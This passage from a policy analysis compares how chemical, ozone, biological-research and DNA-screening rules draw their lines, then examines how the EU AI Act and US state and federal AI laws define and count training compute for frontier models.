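The chemical in the sealed line counts for the OPCW but not under REACH, because the two have different purposes. REACH protects people from exposure, and nobody is exposed to a substance that stays in the line. The OPCW wants to know what a plant is able to make, and someone could take a stable chemical out of the line. Before deciding whether an internal step of AI training counts, lawmakers would similarly need to know whether they are worried about what a developer releases or about what it can build.

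Some companies claimed the light regime for substances that didn't qualify. *ECHA Clarifies the Definition of Intermediates* (2010), by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, reported that national authorities had warned the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) that some industry positions appeared out of line with the definition. In a later case, ECHA decided that one company's diarsenic trioxide, an arsenic compound, did not qualify as an intermediate for the use in question and needed full registration. The classification mattered because the substance had been on the list requiring authorisation since 2012.

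The longest dispute concerned acrylamide, which causes cancer in animals. Manufacturers turn it into polyacrylamide, a material for treating water and making paper. The Netherlands proposed acrylamide as a "substance of very high concern" in 2009, and ECHA put it on the list of candidates for authorisation. In *PPG and SNF v ECHA* (General Court of the European Union, 2015), a producers' group and one of its members challenged the listing. They argued that acrylamide was used only as an intermediate, that REACH exempts intermediates from its authorisation rules, and that ECHA therefore had no power to list it.

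The General Court found that 99.9% of acrylamide was used as an intermediate. The rest went into laboratory gels and grout, which workers inject into cracks to stop water. Grout turns into polyacrylamide as it sets, but the court held that this was not intermediate use because the main purpose was to seal a leak, not to manufacture polyacrylamide.

On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the "main purpose" test in *PPG and SNF v ECHA* (2017), because the definition does not distinguish primary from secondary purposes. The court replaced the test with three conditions. Whoever makes and uses the substance must intend to turn it into another substance, the change must happen through chemical synthesis, and the substance must remain in a controlled environment.

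The court still ruled against the producers, holding that the exemption frees particular uses from the authorisation procedure, while listing depends on a substance's own properties, such as whether it causes cancer. Almost any substance can serve as an intermediate, so the producers' reading would have let dangerous substances escape listing altogether. Companies could go on using acrylamide as an intermediate without authorisation, but ECHA could list it.

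ECHA's *Guidance on intermediates* (2023) contains the rewritten definition, which the agency agreed with the European Commission and member states endorsed in July 2022. A company must now be able to show that the substance was turned into another one, and which one. Using a chemical to plate or paint an object doesn't qualify, even if the chemical reacts in the process. The condition about a controlled environment now largely fills the role intended for the "main purpose" test, and does so better, because an inspector can check pipes and tanks but not which of two purposes is the main one. Grouting a tunnel would have trouble meeting this condition, though the Court of Justice never applied it to grout. The EU had already dealt with grout directly, by banning the sale and use of grout containing 0.1% or more acrylamide after November 2012.

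### The feedstock left out of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It limits their "production", which it defines by subtraction:

counted production = amount made − amount destroyed by approved methods − amount used entirely as feedstock

Feedstock is material that a factory converts into another chemical, and it does not count as production. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes of a banned gas and converts all of it into a refrigerant therefore has a counted production of zero. Excluding feedstock was reasonable on the evidence available to the negotiators, because experts estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5% of it to the air and expected its use to fall.

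Both assumptions proved wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They put typical losses at 3.6%, of which 2.5 percentage points come from making the chemical, 0.5 from distributing it and 0.6 from converting it. For carbon tetrachloride, one of the most important feedstocks, the figure is 4.3%. At the typical rate, about 36 of the 1,000 tonnes above would escape instead of 5. Since feedstock use is 2.63 times its 2000 level and the leak rate is 7.2 times the one assumed, emissions are very roughly 19 times what the original assumption would have implied for 2000.

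The team projected emissions to 2100. If losses fell to 0.5%, chlorine and bromine in the ozone layer over the middle latitudes would return to the 1980 level in 2066, compared with 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) at current loss rates. The projection depends on guesses about demand, particularly for carbon tetrachloride, but the higher leak rate is well supported because atmospheric measurements and surveys of industrial processes give roughly the same estimates.

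The use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock grew without anyone needing to break the rules. Much of the growth came from making the gases that replaced the banned ones, which Western, one of the study's leaders, calls "quite ironic" in Eos' *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*. In Winn (2026), *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, Susan Solomon of MIT, another of the scientists involved, says that production of these substances had "pretty much ceased" except for feedstock. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, wants the exemption closed. Plants can reduce leaks without giving up the feedstock, so a limit on emissions looks easier to defend than a ban on using it.

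The Protocol still requires countries to report how much feedstock they produce and use, even though it sets no limit. Scientists could therefore divide the emissions they measured in the air by reported production and see that the assumed leak rate was wrong.

### Paying factories to destroy a by-product

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a feedstock for plastics such as Teflon. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. Each tonne destroyed counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

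A plant that produced HFC-23 as a by-product at 3% of its HCFC-22 output would get 30 kg of it per tonne of refrigerant, and destroying that gas would earn 351 credits. At €10 a credit, that is about €3,500, more than the refrigerant usually sold for. Destroying the gas cost very little, so a factory could profit from making waste. Officials recognised the risk and limited the credits to existing plants and to a maximum rate of by-product. In Russia, under a related scheme, factories raised their output of waste gas to record levels once the rules let them earn credits for the extra waste. The European Union, the largest market, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

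Global emissions of HFC-23 reached a new high in 2018, although China and India, the main producers, had reported large cuts. A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol now requires countries to destroy this by-product as far as practicable. Requiring destruction avoids the perverse incentive, but someone still has to check that it happens.

### Lists, purpose tests and quantity thresholds compared

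| Type of rule | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| List of named chemicals | Known weapons agents and drug precursors, with little argument about what was covered | Novichok agents until 2020; designer precursors |
| List of families | Close relatives that nobody had yet used | Unrelated substitutes |
| Purpose test | Any weapon, listed or not | Disputed purposes, such as law enforcement; secret intentions |
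| Quantity threshold | Large plants, at a cost small laboratories never bear | Small amounts of very dangerous chemicals; work spread over several sites |

Each site is counted separately, so production spread over several sites can stay below a threshold. Three sites that each make 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical are all below the 30-tonne trigger, though together they make 75 tonnes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked better than the other regimes because it bans chemicals by purpose and uses lists and quantities only to determine who must file declarations and receive inspectors. When the lists proved incomplete in 2018, the ban still applied. The Montreal Protocol had no similar ban covering feedstock, so when leaks turned out to be larger than assumed, the emissions were lawful.

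That arrangement would be hard to copy for AI. A chemical company usually knows what a batch is for. The developer of a general-purpose model builds it to do almost anything, and can truthfully say when training starts that it has no single purpose. AI laws have therefore relied much more on quantity, which is the easiest test to apply but also the most open to disputes about what should be added together.

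## How have rules on dangerous biological research drawn their lines?

Biologists often run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out. A laboratory that alters a virus may get one that is more dangerous, weaker or no different, whereas the owner of a chemical plant knows what the plant will produce. US officials have therefore tried several ways of defining the research they want to control, based on the organism, the kind of experiment, the expected result or the source of funding.

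"Dual-use" research is legitimate work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. "Gain-of-function" research, in its broad sense, gives an organism a new ability or improves an old one. Most of it is routine and safe, such as altering bacteria so they make human insulin. In policy, the phrase usually has the narrower meaning of work that could make a pathogen (an organism that causes disease) spread more easily or cause worse illness. The bitter dispute over American funding of a laboratory in Wuhan is largely about which meaning applies.

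### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The first policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), came amid alarm over experiments that had adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. It set three conditions for counting a government-funded project as dual-use research "of concern". The project had to involve one of 15 listed agents, such as the Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium. It also had to produce, aim to produce, or seem reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent easier to spread or helping it resist treatment. Reviewers also had to judge that someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

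Requiring both a listed agent and a listed effect kept the burden small. A laboratory that studied anthrax without changing it in any of the seven ways faced no extra review. The rule also missed laboratories that made an unlisted virus more transmissible. The list left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and the only influenza viruses on it were highly pathogenic bird flu and the reconstructed 1918 strain. When officials became worried about other flu viruses and coronaviruses two years later, they had to write another rule.

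### Judging a result before it exists

In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses in American laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make MERS, SARS or any influenza virus more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses unless they could reasonably expect the tests to strengthen the viruses.

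The government opened the same document with a much wider definition, describing gain-of-function studies as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. A project could therefore meet that definition and still fall outside the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, written for members of Congress, described the pause as covering projects whose *intent* was to strengthen a virus. That test is narrower than one based on expected results, because a scientist studying how a virus escapes a drug may not want to strengthen it but may have good reason to expect that the experiment will.

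The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that viruses mutate all the time, so it is hard to determine how much deliberate mutation someone might "reasonably" expect to make a virus more dangerous. The government said funding officers and researchers would decide this grant by grant. This allowed for differences between projects, but outsiders could not see how the officers were applying the rule's wording.

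Officials planned to finish a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. In December 2017 the health department, HHS, published a framework for research reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and the funding pause ended the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) summarises the definition as a pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and virulent because someone has enhanced it. The framework excluded pathogens found in nature and did not treat surveillance or the production of vaccine strains as enhancement.

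The 2017 test dropped the list of organisms, so it could cover viruses that nobody had thought to name. But the expected product had to be dangerous to people in two ways at once, which is a high bar, and the framework still depended on a forecast of what the research would produce. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that HHS had given its funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated". Because even an honest forecast can be wrong, one remedy is to add a second trigger based on the result, requiring researchers to stop and report anything more dangerous than they expected. NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, had already put such a condition on one grant, which became the subject of the Wuhan dispute.

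### Was the Wuhan work "gain-of-function"?

From 2014, NIH paid EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study bat coronaviruses. About $600,000 of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Some experiments combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in cells and mice. In 2016, NIH staff decided that the funding pause did not apply, partly because similar combined viruses had turned out weaker in earlier work. As a precaution, they required the researchers to stop and tell the agency if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the one it was based on.

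In one experiment, mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that had funded the grant, of lying to Congress when he denied that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul argued that the viruses had gained a function because the scientists had used animal viruses to make new ones that could infect human cells. Some scientists agreed, including Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Fauci replied that "gain-of-function" had a specific regulatory meaning and that qualified staff had judged the work to fall outside it. NIH later added that nobody had shown that the original bat viruses could infect people,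 and that the result in mice was unexpected.

In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense, but not in the regulated sense. The two sides of the dispute over this funding were describing the same experiments, and each was right under its own definition. The viruses in the grant reports were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic, so neither definition settles where Covid came from.

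The sicker mice don't settle the regulatory question either, because the 2014 and 2017 tests depended on what experts expected beforehand. The critics' better point is that the agency that chose to fund the work also decided what results could reasonably be anticipated, and it had an interest in the answer.

### Two categories, then a ban

In 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier policies into one with two categories. Category 1, much like the 2012 policy, covered work that combined a listed agent with a listed experimental outcome, but its list of agents was longer. Category 2, like the 2017 policy, covered work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and it required a further review within the funding department.

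Universities never had to apply the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it he accused the previous administration of overseeing "dangerous gain-of-function research" too weakly and of approving research funding in China. The order directed officials to end federal funding for such research and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days.

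The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), took more than 14 months and also supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It uses almost the same seven effects as the 2012 policy, but the wording around them has changed.

| | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms covered | 15 listed agents and toxins | Any biological agent able to cause harm |
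| How likely the effect must be | Reasonably anticipated | A "substantial risk" for the ban; a real possibility for review |
| Weakening the protection from a vaccine | Counted only without a clinical or agricultural justification | Counts, with any medical benefit weighed against the harm |
| Recreating an extinct agent | Only agents on the list | Any agent |
| Consequence | Review and a plan to reduce the risk; loss of funding as a last resort | No federal funding |

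The ban and the review apply only to research that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overloads hospitals. Projects with a potential for one of the seven effects go to a single independent board, which checks that they don't fall under the ban. The policy defines that potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of relevant experts, and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. It sets no numerical threshold between a non-trivial likelihood and a substantial risk.

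Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test, this approach can cover an organism that is on no list. It also gives the funding agency an outside recommendation, although the agency still makes the decision. The Wuhan experiments would probably have at least gone to the independent board, since changing which species a virus can infect is one of the seven effects. They would now be ineligible anyway, because the policy bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which include China.

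The researcher still makes the first judgement and must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. The board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If researchers unexpectedly find that their work may fall into the banned category, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or a whole institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years for a violation.

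The changeover isn't complete. The government set two deadlines for agencies' guidance, 120 days in one passage (mid-November 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). Institutions also have until mid-January to set up their own review committees. The suspensions that began under the 2025 order continue until the guidance and the new reviews are in place.

### What broad wording stops

Microbiologists mainly object that such broad categories include research that protects people. To learn whether a vaccine will keep working, scientists may need to study which changes let a virus escape it, which can mean producing some of them. The same knowledge helps people who monitor outbreaks recognise a worrying mutation in a patient or on a farm. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argued in a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,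 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that shutting down research in the broadly defined categories would impede the country's response to future outbreaks. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) made a similar argument.

The suspensions under the 2025 order give some evidence for this. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Some of the suspended work involved antibodies and had no direct link to altering a pathogen.

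The government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defences against biological weapons, and that reviewers should weigh such benefits. The policy also provides a faster review, normally within 30 days, for work needed in a declared emergency or critical to national security. Neither provision helps much with ordinary research, whose benefits are uncertain when a scientist applies for the grant. A researcher who risks a five-year funding ban for a wrong answer may drop the project, and nobody will record that it was lost.

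Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, also has doubts. He thinks the wording leaves so much uncertain that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The uncertainty comes from replacing the 2012 list of 15 names, which a scientist could check in a minute, with the 2026 definition, which requires judgements about probability and consequences for society.

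### Rules that follow the money

All these policies worked mainly as conditions on federal grants. The government can change grant conditions without a vote in Congress, and universities comply because they depend on the money. But a company or foundation that pays for the same experiment with its own funds is outside the ban. In the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research would need new legislation, and it has assigned a group of officials to explore the options. A separate federal law controls who may possess dangerous pathogens, whatever the source of funds, but it covers only those on a list.

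Deciding which money paid for an experiment can also be hard. In 2022 Boston University drew criticism over work on a modified Covid virus. The university argued that it had not needed NIH's clearance because it had paid for the experiment itself, and NIH grants had only helped to develop tools that the team used. But the researchers had acknowledged those grants in their paper. If money for tools doesn't count, an institution can keep an experiment outside the rules by charging only the last step to another account.

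Officials have narrowed this gap by regulating institutions as well as grants. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must now assess all its research in the field, whoever funds it, and report each year any privately funded work that meets either gain-of-function definition. The ban still applies only to federally funded work, and institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight.

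NIH has proposed a similar change to its laboratory safety rules, which currently apply to institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The August 2026 draft would cover research on biohazards generally, including unmodified disease-causing organisms (NIH, 2026). A scientist would no longer fall outside the rules by using a different method, but the rules would still bind only institutions that NIH supports.

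The 2026 policy also separates stages of research. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. As with the research exemptions in some AI laws, the policy's effect depends largely on where the exempt activity stops.

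### DNA orders and a threshold measured in length

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it chemically to a sequence the laboratory sends. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the safeguards that followed, beginning with screening software that companies used voluntarily. The software compares each order with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the company looks into the customer and the purpose of the order.

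A screening rule needs a minimum sequence length, counted in nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A long sequence usually identifies the organism it comes from. Shorter sequences are more often shared by a dangerous organism and its harmless relatives, so a low threshold produces more false alarms for staff to investigate. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the federal screening framework of April 2024 set the minimum at 200 nucleotides, due to drop to 50 in October 2026. The 2025 order required officials to revise or replace that framework before the change took effect.

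Buyers can evade a length threshold for synthetic DNA by splitting their orders, just as they can with tonnage limits on chemicals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported a warning about split orders from Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A lower threshold helps, but letting someone see orders from more than one supplier would address the problem more fully.

The White House issued its new screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes the main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers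 and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and their operators will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Records and reports from many companies give investigators a better chance of connecting related orders.

The new policy also deals with benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out to *Science* that machines already in laboratories are a gap. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it.

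The rules take full effect in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding. They are also tied to government funding, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Firms that screen then have to compete with cheaper rivals, which helps to explain an unusual alliance in favor of a general law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that called on Congress to require screening, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes.

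The Senate and the House each have a bill before them with support from both parties. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make gene synthesis screening mandatory for every company selling to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August 2026. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass a single law early in the next Congress.

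## What do current AI laws say counts as training?

Lawmakers working on AI mostly count computation rather than rely on the kind of forecasts that biology reviewers have to make, so their laws must define what training includes, when it begins and whose work counts toward the total. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this for the most powerful models, and a bill in Congress would do it nationwide. The American texts are nearly identical, but in a few places they differ by a phrase that can determine whether anyone is responsible for a model.

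### The laws and where their numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy in October 2023. It required companies to report on models trained with more operations than that, and set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

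Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had passed 10^26 training operations when Biden chose that threshold. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

California, New York and Illinois kept the number in their own laws. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces its definitions. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the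 Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The federal bill is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists its introduction on 23 July and referral to two committees, and no later action. Like the DNA screening bills, it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

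| | Threshold | Training activities named | When coverage begins | Who has duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning (as examples) | When the provider knows the model will pass the threshold; two weeks to notify | Providers that put the model on the EU market, wherever they are based | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
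| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other "material modifications" | When a developer starts training and intends to pass the threshold | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | As California, for models with a link to New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
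| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | When a developer starts training, with no wording on intention | As California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | As California | As California, but "substantial" for "material" | As Illinois | Frontier developers, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Bill in committee |

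All four American texts apply only to a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. They would therefore not cover a model trained only on genetic sequences, even if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order would have covered such a model above 10^23 operations.

### One model from pre-training onwards

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training, but it doesn't list what training includes. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles.

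The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which enforces these rules, applies both passages. They don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under their general rule, a provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a model) should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

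Because developers merge weights, distil and retrain, the Commission also had to decide what counts as one model, and it chose a broad definition. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, before and after release. If another company modifies the model, a different test applies, based on the share of compute added.

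This prevents a provider from avoiding the threshold by calling a later stage of training a new model. For example, a provider that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning has a single model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^25. If the second stage counted as a new model, neither model would reach the threshold.

Developers often generate synthetic data before pre-training. The compute this uses counts towards the threshold, even though the model's lifecycle, and with it the duty to assess risks continuously, hasn't begun. The Commission also accepts that smaller experimental runs may come before the lifecycle begins. A provider could try to describe an early run as experimental, much as a drug company might propose a late starting material, but the Commission considers a run's purpose as well as its size, which makes that claim harder to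 defend.

It is less clear when counting stops. Recital 111 mentions only work before deployment, while the guidelines tell providers below the threshold to track their compute throughout the lifecycle, including after release. Suppose a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then crosses the threshold by training it with another 3 × 10^24. The Commission evidently expects a notification, but on a narrow reading of the recital, the extra training doesn't count because it happened after deployment. The two passages are consistent if each updated version counts as a new deployment. This is the sensible reading, because otherwise a company could release a model early and do the rest of its training afterwards without that compute counting.

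The broad lifecycle has also created a gap. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that later date to such a model's whole lifecycle. A company that keeps improving an old base model with reinforcement learning therefore keeps the extra time, even if the result is far more capable than the version it first sold. A competitor that pre-trained and released a new model in late 2025 had no grace period. Until the gap closes in August 2027, developers have an incentive to put new effort into post-training.

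### A presumption in Europe and a definition in America

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, but the provider may dispute this.

A provider has to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate passes the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that its model is exceptional, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept the argument that safety measures have made the model harmless, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk. The further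 the model is above the threshold, the harder the case is to make. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company can't exempt a model above that threshold by arguing that it is mediocre, and American officials can't designate a capable model below it.

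The American approach gives companies certainty and doesn't require officials to judge capabilities, but a developer that stops just short of the threshold avoids the rules whatever its model can do. In the EU, the Commission can still act on a model below the threshold, but it must first learn that the model exists, and the provider has no duty to notify it. The EU also has a greater need for a way to exempt models, since its lower threshold of 10^25 covers many that are no longer close to the most advanced.

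Maldonado wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, developed by a federal AI standards centre. This would address efficient models that stay below the threshold, but used alone it would lose the early warning that compute provides. The EU uses compute for notice and capability for the final classification, which keeps the benefits of both.

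### "A preceding foundation model"

In all three state laws, the computing total for a frontier model includes "the original training run", later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well for a company that does all the training itself. If it uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its total is 1.1 × 10^26 and it has a frontier model.

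The wording is less clear when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company, Alder, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Birch, an unrelated company, downloads them and trains the model further with 4 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The better reading is that Alder's run counts and Birch has made a frontier model. Birch could argue that the laws count only one developer's computing, since they refer to modifications "the developer applies", but those words limit only the later modifications. The laws do not restrict "the original training run" to a run that Birch carried out, and they refer to "a" preceding model when legislators could easily have written "its".

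Whether anyone then has duties depends on the separate definition of a frontier developer. California law and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) define this as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Alder used 8 × 10^25 and Birch 4 × 10^25, so neither qualifies. The model is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on it or notify the state if it causes a serious incident.

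The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out that clause. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specification, which includes the original run, so it probably covers Birch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has nearly the same wording.

The Illinois approach creates a different problem. If Alder's model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and two students fine-tuned it over a weekend, then on the reading that covers Birch, the students would also have trained a frontier model and would have to provide a transparency report when they shared it. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's guide to the New York law, says that companies that only use, host, license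 or build applications on other people's models aren't frontier developers. Its list doesn't mention companies that fine-tune them.

California's extra clause therefore protects small modifiers but does not cover Birch. A law could separate the two cases by setting a minimum for the compute a later developer adds, but none of the American texts does so.

New York and Illinois make it harder for companies to evade the law by deliberately dividing a run. Both states define a "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". If Alder and Birch had planned the split together, they would count as one person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations. An investigator would still need contracts or messages to prove the plan. California's definitions have no such wording, and its rule on affiliates applies only to revenue.

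In their compute counts, the states include other "material modifications", while the FRONTIER Act includes any other "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in "how such model is deployed", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. That definition is a reasonable trigger for a new transparency report, but it makes little sense in a compute count because releasing weights takes no training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning still count because the bill names them separately. A new training method that was neither might not count, and the regulations that the bill requires on the subject could only interpret the definition, not replace it.

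### "Initiated the training"

Each American text covers a developer that has "initiated" training as well as one that has finished. Without the word "initiated", a company could run an unfinished model internally for months before any rule applied. The word also makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by hiring a contractor to do the training, since the client plausibly initiated it.

It fits badly with the rest of the definition, though. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so no such model exists on the first day of a run. California and New York solve this problem by also counting the operations a developer "intends to use", so Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to check whether their training exceeds the threshold or "is intended to exceed" it.

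Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act contain no wording about intention. A court might infer it, because "initiated" would otherwise add almost nothing. If courts do not infer it, the developer is covered only once the run crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations. A 90-day run using 1.5 × 10^26 operations at a steady rate would cross it on day 60.

The bill weakens the word further by limiting foundation models to those "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A half-trained model that nobody uses may not meet that condition. Congress usually adds such language to establish its constitutional power to legislate, and courts tend to interpret it broadly, but a company could still argue that it excludes such a model.

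The date a company becomes a frontier developer matters most for duties that apply during development. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop" a frontier model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a company becomes a frontier developer only on day 60 of a training run, the Secretary might have no power to stop the run on day 50.

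A test based on intention is also weaker than the EU's, which requires a provider to give notice if it can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to pass the threshold. A developer might plan to use 9 × 10^25 operations but keep extra chips on hand in case the results are promising. It could deny intending to pass 10^26 operations, but it would struggle to deny that it could foresee doing so. The same difference between intent and expectation arose over the 2014 pause on virus research.

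### What revenue floors let out

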